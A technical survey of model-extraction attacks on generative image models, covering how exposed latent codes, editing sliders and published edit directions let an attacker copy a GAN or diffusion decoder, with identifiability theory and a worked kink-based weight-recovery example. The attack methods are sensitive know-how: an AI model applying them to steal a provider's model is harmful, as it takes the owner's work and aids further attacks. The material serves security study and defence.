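# Model extraction through exposed latent representations: can an editing interface give away a generative model?

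## Latent codes, editing interfaces and what a thief could take

Model extraction, or model stealing, is an attack on a machine learning model that its owner keeps private but lets people use through a service. The attacker sends inputs, records the outputs and uses them to recover the model's weights (the numbers set by training) or to build a second model that behaves like the first. A successful thief pays for queries instead of the data, computing time and skilled people needed to train a good model. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) counted 97 papers with methods for stealing a model's behaviour. Of these, 47 describe attacks on image classifiers, which take in a picture and return a label, and the work on other kinds of model is scattered.

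A generative model takes in a list of numbers, called the latent code, and returns a picture or some other output. Some services let users change this code, usually indirectly, for example with a slider that makes a face look older. Such a control may reveal something about the model that the pictures alone do not. Most of the direct evidence concerns generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older family of image generators than the diffusion models behind most image services today.

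### From a code to a picture

The generator is a function $G$ that turns a latent code $z$ into a picture $x = G(z)$. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes the code as an alternative representation of the data, typically with fewer numbers than the picture. In ordinary use, the service draws each code at random from a simple distribution called the prior, and every new draw gives a new picture. The prior is usually Gaussian, which here means that each number in the code comes independently from a bell curve.

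A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator makes pictures, and the discriminator tries to tell them from the real pictures in the training set. Training continues until neither network improves, after which the developer normally discards the discriminator and deploys only the generator. The generator's weights no longer change, so in the simplest case the same code always gives the same picture. An attacker who collects pairs of codes and pictures therefore has exact input-output samples of the function they want to copy.

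StyleGAN, which Karras, Laine and Aila presented in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), is the generator on which much of the editing work rests. Its code $z$ has 512 numbers. A mapping network of 8 layers turns $z$ into an intermediate code $w$, also of 512 numbers. A synthesis network of 18 layers, two for each resolution from 4×4 up to 1024×1024, then builds the picture. Oddly, the synthesis network does not start from the code at all. It starts from a constant block of numbers that it learned in training, and $w$ comes in from the side at every layer. There a learned transformation turns $w$ into a "style", a scale $y_s$ and an offset $y_b$ for each channel $h_i$ of the half-built picture, and the layer computes

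$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(h_i, y) = y_{s,i}\,\frac{h_i - \mu(h_i)}{\sigma(h_i)} + y_{b,i}.$$

The fraction removes the channel's previous mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, and the style sets new ones. Each style therefore controls a single convolution, after which the next layer normalises again and overrides it.

This is why different layers control different things. Suppose the layers at 4×4 and 8×8 receive the $w$ of face B while all the others receive the $w$ of face A. The resulting picture has B's pose, face shape, general hairstyle and eyeglasses, with A's colours and finer features. If only the layers from 64×64 upwards receive B's code, the picture has little more of B than the colour scheme and fine texture. At the extreme, each layer can have its own code. *Prior Image-Constrained Reconstruction using Style-Based Generative Models* (2021) describes this larger space, W+, as a stack of one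 $w$ per layer, which for an 18-layer StyleGAN comes to 9,216 numbers. The generator can match a given picture more closely when the codes may differ between layers.

The prior on $z$ is fixed, so the training data must fit into it. If the data contain no long-haired men, the map from codes to features has to bend, because no region of $z$ should produce them. The code $w$ need not follow any fixed distribution. Karras and colleagues argued that training would therefore straighten the map from $w$ to features, so that features such as age or hair length lie more nearly along the straight lines an editing tool needs. Their measurements supported this argument.

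StyleGAN also adds random noise to every pixel after each convolution, which complicates extraction. The noise determines where individual hairs, freckles and pores fall, but does not affect pose or identity. Unless the service also fixes the noise, two calls with the same code can return the same person with hairs in different places, and a copy of the function from $z$ to $x$ can be exact only up to such detail.

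Diffusion models have parts that correspond to these. Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026) give the standard account of latent diffusion models in *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*. An encoder compresses pictures into smaller blocks of numbers, and a decoder expands such blocks back into pictures. To make a new picture, the model starts from a noisy block $z_T$, cleans it step by step with a denoising network, and decodes the final block $z_0$ into the picture $x = D(z_0)$. In the diffusion model they tested, $z_0$ had 8×8×128 = 8,192 numbers, which the decoder turned into a 512×512 colour picture of 786,432 values.

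Either the starting noise $z_T$ or the compressed image $z_0$ could count as the latent code here. The starting noise plays the same role as $z$ in a GAN, as the random Gaussian input from which generation begins. The compressed image is more like a code at an inner layer, because most of the computation has already been done by that point. Flow models also begin with Gaussian noise, and turn it into an image (or a compressed one) by following a learned velocity field in small steps.

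Users seldom work with the noise directly. They see a seed, an integer that starts the random number routine that generates the noise. The same seed with the same prompt, settings and software gives the same picture, barring small numerical differences. A seed is useless for editing because even adjacent seeds, such as 41 and 42, give unrelated noise. It may be more useful to an attacker, because anyone who knows the shape of the noise block and which random number routine the service runs can use the seed to recompute the noise, which is the model's latent code. Text-driven models also take a prompt, which determines much of the picture and which StyleGAN does not have, so results on GAN codes do not automatically apply to starting noise.

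### How a slider edits a picture

The basic recipe for editing comes from Shen, Gu and colleagues, in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, who call their method InterFaceGAN. Take some function $f$ that scores a picture for one feature, say age. They proposed that the score depends linearly on where the code lies:

$$f(G(z)) = \lambda\, n^{\top} z,$$

where $n$ is a vector of length one and $\lambda$ a positive number. The codes with score zero form a flat boundary with young faces on one side and old faces on the other, and $n$ points straight across it. To find $n$, they fitted a linear classifier (a support vector machine) for the feature. The edit is then an addition:

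$$z_{\text{edit}} = z + \alpha n.$$

Here $n$ is the edit direction and $\alpha$ is the slider position, positive for older and negative for younger. Since $n^{\top}n = 1$, the score changes by $\lambda\alpha$ if the linear assumption holds. The service then runs the generator again on the new code, without retraining it or retouching any pixels.

Linearity is an assumption about a trained network, and the evidence for it is that the edits work. Shen and colleagues found usable directions for age, gender, smile, eyeglasses and pose, and one for picture quality that could be used to remove the generator's errors. The directions are not always independent. In one example, moving a face towards old age also tended to make it male. To correct this, they subtracted from the age direction $n_1$ its component along the gender direction $n_2$, leaving $n_1 - (n_1^{\top} n_2)\,n_2$, which changes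 the age and barely affects the gender.

Editing a real photograph takes an extra step, inversion, because the photograph did not come from the generator and has no code. Either an optimiser adjusts a code until the generated picture resembles the photograph, or a separate encoder network estimates the code in one pass. Shen and colleagues got poor results when they inverted an older generator, Progressive GAN, and in one case an East Asian face came out as a Western one. They got much better results with StyleGAN when they let every layer have its own $w$. A photo-editing app built this way may therefore use inner-layer codes on the server even though its user sees a single slider marked "age".

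In such an app, the user learns $\alpha$ and sees the picture before and after the edit, while the code and the direction stay on the server. If the app also displayed the code, the user could compute $\alpha n$ by subtracting the code before a slider move from the code after it.

### Five levels of access

Services can expose a generator to very different degrees, and the differences decide which attacks are even possible. In rising order of exposure:

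1. Outputs only. The user presses a button and receives a picture made from a random code that never leaves the server.
2. Named sliders over a hidden code. The user sets "age" or "smile" and watches the picture change, without seeing the code or the edit direction.
3. Readable code. The service returns the code with the picture, perhaps so that users can save a face and come back to it. The user cannot choose the code.
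4. Writable code. The user sends any code and receives its picture. An attacker can then pick inputs to suit the attack: all zeros, or a code and its nearest neighbour.
5. Reading or writing at an inner layer. In StyleGAN this means $w$ or the separate styles of the 18 layers; in latent diffusion it means the compressed image $z_0$. Access here cuts the network in two, and an attacker can go after the synthesis network or the decoder without dealing with anything upstream of it.

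A real product may not fit a single level of access. If a diffusion service lets users enter a seed, a casual user has outputs-only access, but someone who can reproduce the noise from that seed has close to readable access to the latent code.

The security literature uses coarser categories. *GAN-Leaks* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2020) separates a full black-box generator, from which the attacker passively receives samples, from a partial black-box generator, where the attacker also knows each sample's latent code and so has input-output pairs. The attacker has more access with a white-box generator, whose internals are open, and more still in the rare case where the developer has also published the discriminator. Chen and colleagues considered the partial black box realistic because developers want to keep ownership of the trained model while letting users control the properties of its output,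 as in face editing, and users get that control by manipulating the latent code. An editing interface fits this description, but a slider over a hidden code gives users control without revealing the input-output pairs.

*Property Inference Attacks Against GANs*, by Zhou, Chen and colleagues, uses the term "partial black-box" with a different meaning. Its partial black-box attacker constructs the latent code and feeds it to the generator, whereas the attacker in the earlier paper reads the code.

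Both papers also study attacks on the training data rather than on the model. Chen and colleagues study membership inference, where the attacker has a particular record, such as a patient's scan, and wants to know whether it was in the training set. Zhou and colleagues study property inference, where the attacker wants a fact about the training set as a whole, such as its proportion of men. In extraction, the attacker wants a working copy of the generator. An attacker can get that copy without learning about any single training picture, or identify a patient's scan as training data without needing a copy. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) do point out in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* that a close copy of a model makes membership inference against it easier. But a finding that latent codes help with one kind of attack does not show that they help with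 the other.

Zhou and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about assuming that choosing the latent codes makes an attack more accurate. When the team estimated the share of men in a training set of celebrity faces, random samples from a full black box gave an average error of 2.4 percentage points, while codes optimised beforehand on the team's own GANs gave 9.8. Across their comparisons, the chosen codes did better only when the attacker had few samples, around 100 to 125. In those cases choosing the codes saved queries, but it did not improve the best estimate. Whether the same is true of stealing the generator needs separate experiments.

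### Four things to take

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two motives for extracting a model, theft and reconnaissance. Attackers motivated by theft want to use the model without paying for it. Those motivated by reconnaissance want a copy on their own machine that they can study to prepare a further attack on the original. Attackers with different motives will want to take different things.

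The most an attacker could take is the target's weights, which is called parameter recovery. With them, the attacker can run the generator offline, retrain it for other purposes and search for new edit directions. But querying can't identify the exact weights, because different sets of weights can compute the same function. In a network built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, multiplying everything going into a unit by a positive number $c$ and dividing everything coming out of it by $c$ leaves the network's output unchanged. The order of the units within a layer is also arbitrary. An attacker can at best recover one of these equivalent sets of weights, so success means that the recovered network gives the target's output for every possible input. Jagielski and colleagues prove that checking this is NP-hard in general, even with both sets of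 weights available, so in practice researchers compare outputs on samples or compare weights after aligning the units. Their work is on classifiers, but the rescaling argument also applies to generators that use ReLU units.

A mapping copy is a network with its own weights that produces the same picture as the target when given the same code. Saved codes therefore produce the same faces in both networks, and an edit direction found on the copy should work on the original. For reconnaissance, the copy may be nearly as useful as the target's weights. To test a copy, one draws new codes from the prior, runs each through both networks and measures the difference between the two pictures, either in pixels or with a perceptual distance that follows human judgements of similarity.

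A distribution copy only has to produce pictures that look like a random sample from the target, and its codes bear no relation to the target's. That is enough for a thief who wants an endless supply of convincing faces, and the copy can also be a starting point for training a different generator. Hu and Pang (2021), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models*, fine-tuned a stolen generator of bedroom pictures to make classrooms and got better results than by training from scratch.

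Pair-by-pair comparison makes no sense for a distribution copy, because there are no pairs. The usual measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A ready-trained classifier, the Inception network, turns every picture in two large sets into a vector of 2,048 features. One then summarises each set by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of its vectors, as if they were Gaussian, and computes

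$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

The first term roughly compares the average pictures, and the second compares the variety around them. A lower distance means the two sets of pictures are more alike. For scale, Karras and colleagues reduced the distance between generated and real faces on their own dataset from 8.04 with the older Progressive GAN to 4.40 with StyleGAN.

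FID does not measure whether each code produces the right picture. A copy that made all the target's pictures with the codes shuffled would get a perfect score. FID is also a poor measure of how closely individual pictures match. Rebuffi and colleagues hid watermarks in generated pictures by two methods and compared the results with the originals. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares pictures pixel by pixel and is higher for closer matches, was 31 decibels for one method and 43 for the other. Yet their FIDs were 11.42 and 10.84, against 10.66 with no watermark. A low FID between copy and target is therefore evidence of a distribution copy, but not evidence for or against a mapping copy.

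Hu and Pang use FID to measure both fidelity, the distance between the copy's pictures and the target's, and accuracy, the distance between the copy's pictures and the target's training data. For both, a smaller number is better. *Model Extraction and Defenses on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021), an earlier version of the same work, swaps the two terms, so fidelity in one version corresponds to accuracy in the other. For classifiers, Oliynyk and colleagues define accuracy as the share of test pictures that the copy labels correctly and fidelity as the share on which it agrees with the target, including the target's mistakes. For both of these measures, a higher number is better.

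The least an attacker might take is a proxy for one attribute or one edit. The proxy might only map a latent code to an apparent age, which under InterFaceGAN's linear assumption takes little more than the vector $n$, or it might only reproduce the ageing filter. It succeeds if it gives the same score or edited picture as the service on inputs it was not trained on. *Good Artists Copy, Great Artists Steal* (2021) attacks an image-translation GAN, a filter-type model that takes in one picture and returns an altered one. The attack queries the model's interface to train a surrogate with comparable function. The model's inputs and outputs are ordinary pictures, so this kind of attacker may never need to see a latent code.

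## Theory: what code and image pairs reveal that images alone do not

Suppose a face service returns every picture together with its latent code. An attacker who saves $N$ of these answers holds pairs $(z_i, x_i)$ with $x_i = G(z_i)$, and copying the generator becomes ordinary regression. The attacker picks a network $\hat G_\theta$ and adjusts its weights $\theta$ to make

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \hat G_\theta(z_i) - x_i \rVert^2$$

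as small as possible. The developer had a harder job, because photographs come without codes. The attacker has the correct picture for every input and can measure each error directly. With more pairs, fewer functions fit them all. If $G$ is continuous, only $G$ itself fits in the limit of unlimited pairs, at least on the codes that the prior can produce. Where a StyleGAN service adds fresh noise to each picture, the regression settles on the average picture for each code, so the copy loses only the detail that the noise controls. None of this bounds $N$ or guarantees that training will find the best weights, and how many pairs a real generator needs is a matter for experiment.

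Without the codes, the attacker has only the pictures $x_i$, a sample from the generator's output distribution. Let $R$ be a transformation of codes that preserves the prior, so that $Rz$ follows the same distribution as $z$. Then $G'(z) = G(Rz)$ is a different function from $G$ but has exactly the same output distribution, so the attacker cannot distinguish the two from pictures alone, however many there are.

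A Gaussian prior has many such transformations. Its density is proportional to $e^{-\lVert z\rVert^2/2}$, which depends only on the code's distance from the origin, so every rotation preserves it. A rotation in 512 dimensions has $512 \times 511 / 2 = 130{,}816$ free angles. Other such transformations bend the space. In two dimensions, for example, rotating each code about the origin by an angle equal to its distance from the origin preserves the Gaussian but turns a straight line through the origin, such as a slider might follow, into a spiral.

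### A generator with three pixels

A generator small enough to work out by hand shows how much each kind of access gives away. It is a made-up illustration, not a result from the literature. The code has two numbers, each drawn independently from a standard Gaussian, and the picture has three pixels:

$$G(z) = Az, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The pictures then follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, which their covariance describes completely:

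$$AA^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

An attacker who sees only pictures can estimate this matrix as accurately as they like and will never learn anything more. Now let $R$ turn the code by 90 degrees, taking $(z_1, z_2)$ to $(-z_2, z_1)$. The rotated generator has the matrix

$$AR = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -2 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and multiplying $AR$ by its own transpose gives the same covariance. Yet for the code $(1,0)$ the original generator returns $(2,0,1)$ and the rotated one returns $(0,1,1)$.

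With a writable code, two queries are enough to recover $A$, because the codes $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ return its two columns. A readable code works just as well here. If the service happens to draw $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, it returns the pictures $(2,1,2)$ and $(2,-1,0)$. Half their sum is the first column, and half their difference is the second.

Suppose instead that the code stays hidden and the service offers one slider, with edit direction $(1,0)$. Moving it by $\alpha$ changes every picture by $\alpha\,(2,0,1)$. One picture before the move and one after it are enough to copy this edit, and the attacker can then apply it to any picture without knowing its code. The slider also narrows down the rest of the generator. Subtracting the slider's contribution from the covariance leaves

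$$AA^{\top} - \begin{pmatrix}2\\0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0\\0&1&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

so the second column of $A$ must be $(0,1,1)$ or its negative. That is an accident of having only two numbers in the code. With 512 numbers, one slider would leave every rotation of the other 511 dimensions open.

The trick of copying an edit as a fixed vector fails once the generator is nonlinear. Put a ReLU in the first pixel, so that $G(z) = (2\max(z_1,0),\; z_2,\; z_1+z_2)$, and move the slider by one. A picture with code $(1,0)$ changes by $(2,0,1)$, as before. A picture with code $(-3,0)$ changes by $(0,0,1)$, because the first pixel was dark and stays dark. For small moves of any smooth generator,

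$$G(z + \alpha n) - G(z) \approx \alpha\, J(z)\, n,$$

where the Jacobian $J(z)$ holds the derivative of every pixel with respect to every number in the code. In the linear generator the Jacobian is $A$ everywhere, but in a trained one it varies from code to code. An age slider may grey the beard on one face and have no beard to grey on the next.

The attacker can still copy the slider, but must learn a function from pictures to changes and needs before-and-after pairs from many different faces. Such a function exists as long as different codes give different pictures. The picture before the edit then determines the code, which determines the picture after the edit.

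### What the output distribution can determine

Statisticians call a model identifiable if the distribution of its outputs determines its hidden parts. The linear case has long been settled, as Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) recount in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*. Gaussian codes leave a rotation undetermined, an ambiguity that non-Gaussian codes remove. In the non-Gaussian case, independent component analysis (ICA) recovers independent signals from observed mixtures of them, up to the signals' order and scale. So if the three-pixel generator drew its codes from, say, a uniform distribution, images alone would nearly determine it.

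Changing the prior does not help when the generator is nonlinear. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that if nothing restricts the function from signals to observations, there are always infinitely many solutions, and they differ by more than order and scale. For example, if we stretch two independent uniform numbers separately until each is Gaussian, rotate the pair, and undo the stretching, we get two independent uniform numbers again, but each now depends on both of the old ones. Hyvärinen and Pajunen did find uniqueness up to a rotation in two dimensions for functions that preserve angles locally and meet some further assumptions, but there is no reason to expect a face generator to preserve angles.

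Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a sharper version in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). If a code has at least two numbers and they are independent under the prior, infinitely many one-to-one transformations preserve the prior while making every old number affect every new one. An attacker could therefore have a perfect copy of the target's image distribution in which changing one number of the code corresponds to changing all the numbers in the target's code.

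Their theorem covers arbitrary generators, and they point out that real ones may have structure that helps. But if an attacker suspects that the target is a StyleGAN and trains another one, the codes are unlikely to match. The copy's first layer starts from random weights that favour no particular order of the code's numbers, so the order would almost certainly be wrong even if everything else matched. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, generators trained jointly with an encoder, to test whether they would separate known features of simple pictures. The random seed and training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the team could not pick out the good models without labels. They were not copying a target, but an attacker with only images has a similar problem, because even if one of many copies had the right codes, the attacker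 could not tell which one from the images.

Extra information can reduce the ambiguity considerably. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) first shows that a model is unidentifiable whenever its prior is the same for all outputs. It then lets the prior depend on something the observer can see, such as a class label or the time of recording. The paper assumes that the generator is one-to-one, that the code's numbers are independent given the label, with distributions from a standard class that includes the Gaussian, and that the labels change these distributions in enough different ways. The remaining ambiguity is a linear mixing plus a separate, possibly nonlinear, rescaling of each number. The linear part often reduces to a reordering.

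A service that labels its pictures by class doesn't automatically meet these conditions. Class-conditional GANs normally draw $z$ from the same Gaussian for every class and feed in the class separately, so the label carries no information about $z$.

Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, put such results into one formula. Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of generators under consideration and $\mathcal P$ the set of possible priors. They assume that every generator in $\mathcal F$ is one-to-one and that all of them can produce the same set of pictures. The ambiguity that remains is then exactly

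$$\mathcal A(\mathcal F) \cap \mathcal A(\mathcal P).$$

The set $\mathcal A(\mathcal P)$ contains the transformations of codes that turn one allowed prior into another, and $\mathcal A(\mathcal F)$ contains those that arise from mapping a code to an image with one allowed generator and back to a code with the inverse of another. With a single fixed Gaussian prior and unrestricted generators, all the rotations and twists remain possible. The fixed prior does rule out rescaling, which would change the Gaussian. StyleGAN learns the distribution of its intermediate code $w$ instead of fixing it, so an attacker who copies the synthesis network from images alone faces more ambiguity than one who starts from $z$.

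Some generators' mappings can be determined from their outputs alone. One of Xi and Bloem-Reddy's examples is a triangular generator, in which output $k$ depends only on the first $k$ numbers of the code and increases with the $k$-th. The linear version is the familiar result that a covariance matrix has exactly one triangular square root with positive diagonal entries. The example requires as many outputs as code numbers, so it does not describe a network that turns 512 numbers into a million pixels.

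Under this theory, an edit direction from the service's sliders is useless in a distribution copy made from images alone. Xi and Bloem-Reddy consider two laboratories whose models fit the same data perfectly but differ by a transformation $T$ of the codes. Shifting the same number in the code by the same amount has the same effect on every picture in both models only if $T$ is a translation, and the only translation that preserves a fixed Gaussian is zero. The attacker could still label some of the copy's faces by age and fit a new direction, as in InterFaceGAN.

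If the service itself offers a slider, the attacker can do better, even with a hidden code. Xi and Bloem-Reddy also study models that draw codes from several known distributions, and a slider creates this situation, although they do not make the connection. At position zero, freshly drawn codes follow a standard Gaussian. At position $\alpha$, they follow the same Gaussian with its centre moved to $\alpha n$. If the generator is one-to-one, the two densities at a picture $x = G(z)$ have the ratio

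$$\frac{p_\alpha(x)}{p_0(x)} = \exp\!\left(\alpha\, n^{\top} z - \tfrac{\alpha^2}{2}\right).$$

An attacker can estimate the left side by training a classifier to tell pictures made at one slider position from pictures made at another. This gives $n^{\top}z$, the picture's position along the slider's axis, without seeing the code. Ten sliders with independent directions would give ten such coordinates. The rest of the code would remain unidentified, consistent with Xi and Bloem-Reddy's result that shifted Gaussians resolve only the dimensions their centres span. The argument needs unlimited samples and a known slider scale, so it shows only what is possible in principle.

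### The computing cost of a copy

Identifiability theory assumes unlimited data and computing, which an attacker doesn't have. Separate research studies how fast the best algorithm can run, and codes make a large difference to that speed too.

The main result for images without codes is that even simple generators can be hard to learn. *Learning (Very) Simple Generative Models Is Hard* (Chen, Li and Li, 2022) considers generators with a single hidden layer, in which each output is a sum of only about $\log d$ ReLU units for a code of $d$ numbers. It shows that no efficient statistical query algorithm can learn all of these from samples. Such an algorithm never looks at single samples but asks for averages over the distribution, each accurate to within some tolerance. Almost all popular learning methods fit this description. The number of queries they need grows faster than any power of $d$,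 even if the thief only wants a distribution copy and doesn't care what network produces it.

The proof hides a signal along one secret direction in the output space. In every other direction, the outputs look exactly Gaussian. Along the secret direction their distribution is far from Gaussian, but its mean, variance and further moments up to a high degree match those of a Gaussian almost perfectly. An algorithm that tests averages detects nothing unusual unless it happens to test close to the secret direction, and high-dimensional space has too many directions to try.

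The same networks become easy to learn when the attacker can choose the codes. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) gives an algorithm for any one-hidden-layer ReLU network with a single output. Its running time and number of queries grow only polynomially with the code length, the number of units, the size of the weights and the accuracy required, and it outputs a network whose average squared error over Gaussian inputs is as small as the attacker asks. Running it on each output in turn would learn the family of networks on which the sampling algorithms fail. The algorithm works because a ReLU network is linear along a line of inputs except at kinks, where a unit switches on or off, and the change of slope at a kink reveals that unit's weights.

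Chen, Klivans and Meka aimed at approximation because exact recovery is impossible for some networks. With $\sigma$ for the ReLU, the one-input network

$$F(x) = \sigma(x-a) + \sigma(x-a-\delta) - \sigma(2x-2a-\delta)$$

is zero everywhere except for a small bump between $a$ and $a+\delta$. To find the bump, an attacker needs on the order of $1/\delta$ queries, and $\delta$ can be as small as one likes. In a generator this would be a feature that appears only for a tiny sliver of codes. A thief who missed it would hardly notice.

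The bump requires three units to cancel exactly, and a slight change to any weight spoils the cancellation. In *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, Daniely and Granot (2021) showed that exact recovery is possible for all one-hidden-layer networks except a set of volume zero. The number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the number of hidden units times the code length. They extended this result to many networks with two hidden layers, including most of those whose first hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the second hidden layer.

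One step of their algorithm repeats the three-pixel calculation. Near a point with no kink, $d+1$ queries recover the linear function that the network computes there. For a code of 512 numbers, 513 carefully chosen codes would reveal how the network responds to every small change around one face. StyleGAN is not piecewise linear, because it divides by the spread of each channel, so these theorems do not cover it. An attacker could only estimate its local behaviour this way.

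By this measure, readable codes help an attacker less than writable ones, because they provide random pairs rather than pairs with chosen codes. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) proved in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* that statistical query algorithms cannot efficiently learn all networks with two hidden layers from random pairs with Gaussian inputs, even when the outputs contain no noise. They also proved lower bounds for learners that can choose their inputs, but for networks with some larger fixed number of layers. The regression argument at the start of this section therefore shows that the pairs contain enough information to recover the network, but not that every network can be recovered efficiently.

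These hardness results offer a developer little reassurance because they concern the worst case. They show that for each efficient algorithm, some network in the family defeats it, which doesn't imply that a particular trained generator is hard to copy. The hard networks of Chen, Li and Li produce outputs that no efficient statistical test can tell from Gaussian noise, so a developer who wants faces can't use them. The target generator was itself learned from samples. Its developer trained it on unlabelled photographs with standard methods, and a thief can apply the same methods to the service's output. Chen, Li and Li cite the practical success of generative models as a reason to look for conditions under which learning is efficient. A guarantee for a service would need a different theorem, showing that the kind of networks that training produces are hard to copy.

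### What published edit directions disclose

Some developers may publish their edit directions, or ship them in an app, while keeping the weights private. InterFaceGAN fits each direction to labelled faces, so the direction reflects both the whole generator and the labels. *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (Shen and Zhou, 2020) introduced another popular method, SeFa (short for semantic factorization), which computes directions directly from the weights.

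SeFa looks only at the first step of the generator, $y = Az + b$, where $A$ is now a matrix of trained weights. Moving the code by $\alpha n$ changes $y$ by $\alpha A n$, whatever the code was. The later layers then turn the same change in $y$ into different changes in different pictures. Shen and Zhou reasoned that directions with a large effect on $y$ should have a visible effect on the picture, and looked for the unit vector $n$ that maximises $\lVert An\rVert^2$. Setting the derivative to zero under the constraint $n^{\top}n = 1$ gives

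$$A^{\top}A\,n = \lambda n,$$

so the best directions are the eigenvectors of $A^{\top}A$ with the largest eigenvalues. For StyleGAN, they stack the matrices that turn the code into the styles of the chosen layers and treat the stack as one $A$. The calculation takes less than a second and needs no sample pictures.

Shen and Zhou's method found directions for pose and gender that worked about as well as InterFaceGAN's. It found no direction for eyeglasses, which they attribute to glasses being too small a variation. They also built an interface in which users tune the directions and label what each one does.

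What publication gives away follows from the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as $A = U\Sigma V^{\top}$. Here $U$ and $V$ have orthogonal columns of length one, and $\Sigma$ is diagonal with non-negative entries, the singular values. Substituting gives

$$A^{\top}A = V\Sigma^2V^{\top},$$

so SeFa's directions are the columns of $V$. Publishing all of them in order discloses $V$ up to signs, provided the singular values differ, and the ranking of the singular values. It discloses neither their sizes nor $U$.

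In a StyleGAN layer with 512 channels, for example, each channel needs a scale and an offset, so $A$ has $1{,}024 \times 512 = 524{,}288$ weights. A complete set of 512 orthogonal directions has 130,816 degrees of freedom, the same as a rotation and about a quarter of the number of weights. A typical editing tool might publish five directions, which have 2,545 degrees of freedom, or about half a percent. Neither set is enough to determine any single weight.

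How much the directions reveal depends on the implementation. *OptGAN* (2022) notes that users of SeFa usually normalise $A$ first. If they scale every row to length one, the directions carry no information about the original row lengths. If the developer also publishes the eigenvalues, the attacker can rebuild $A^{\top}A$ and so knows the first layer up to a rotation of its output. A generator designed for clean edits may reveal as much without the eigenvalues. *Householder Projector for Unsupervised Latent Semantics Discovery* (2023) retrains StyleGAN so that $A$ is orthogonal and of low rank, which makes its non-zero singular values all equal.

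In the three-pixel generator, publishing the directions would be a disaster. There

$$A^{\top}A = \begin{pmatrix}5&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

and SeFa's directions are about $(0.96, 0.29)$ and $(-0.29, 0.96)$. Images alone reveal $AA^{\top} = U\Sigma^2U^{\top}$, which supplies $U$ and $\Sigma$, and the directions supply the missing $V$. Together they determine $A$ except for a sign per direction, and watching which way each slider moves the picture settles the signs.

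This attack does not work on a deep generator, because the covariance of the first layer's output $y$ is not visible in the images. Published directions for such a generator give the attacker a set of axes in the target's code space, which are useful only to someone who can write codes to the service or already has a copy of the mapping. *Region-Based Semantic Factorization in GANs* (2022) computes directions from the Jacobian of the pixels instead of the first layer's weights, to edit one region of an image without changing the rest. These directions depend on every layer between the code and the pixels. An attacker who can write codes can estimate the same Jacobian by making small changes to the code, so publishing the directions saves that attacker some queries but reveals little that the interface did not already expose.

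## Exact weight recovery from chosen inputs

The query algorithms in the previous section approximate a network with one hidden layer by searching for kinks, where a ReLU unit switches on or off. Cryptographers have used the same idea to attack deeper networks. Their attacks work through one layer at a time and recover the weights themselves, in good cases to ten decimal places. Cryptographers treat a network much like a cipher because both alternate linear steps with simple non-linear ones, and an attacker can learn something about either by changing the input slightly and watching the output.

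The experiments below attack classifiers and small test networks, not generators or decoders. Applying their results to generators is therefore an inference that depends on conditions many image services do not meet.

### One neuron by hand

Take a network with two inputs, a single ReLU neuron and two outputs. The neuron has weights $(3,4)$ and bias $-5$, and it feeds the outputs with weights 2 and 1:

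$$F(x)=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\max(3x_1+4x_2-5,\;0).$$

To find the kink, the attacker holds $x_2$ at 0.5 and queries $x_1=0$ and $x_1=2$, which return $(0,0)$ and $(6,3)$. One more query close to each end shows that the slope is zero on the left and $(6,3)$ per unit on the right. Lines through the two endpoints with these slopes meet at $x_1=1$, so the attacker predicts a kink at $(1,\,0.5)$ and queries that point to check. Cryptographers call such an input, where a neuron's weighted sum plus bias is exactly zero, a critical point. If the interval held several kinks, the prediction would usually fail, and the attacker would split the interval and try again.

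The attacker then measures the Jacobian on both sides of the kink. It is zero where the neuron is off, so the difference is

$$J_{\text{on}}-J_{\text{off}}=\begin{pmatrix}6&8\\3&4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every row is a multiple of $(3,4)$ and every column a multiple of $(2,1)$. One switch thus reveals the directions of the neuron's input and output weights, but only the product of their lengths, $5\times\sqrt5\approx 11.2$. For example, a neuron with input weights $(6,8)$, bias $-10$ and output weights 1 and 0.5 computes the same function.

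The incoming weights, scaled to length one, are $(0.6,\,0.8)$. The neuron's sum must be zero at the critical point $(1,\,0.5)$, so the scaled bias is $-(0.6\times1+0.8\times0.5)=-1$. This is the true bias divided by 5, the length of the original weight vector.

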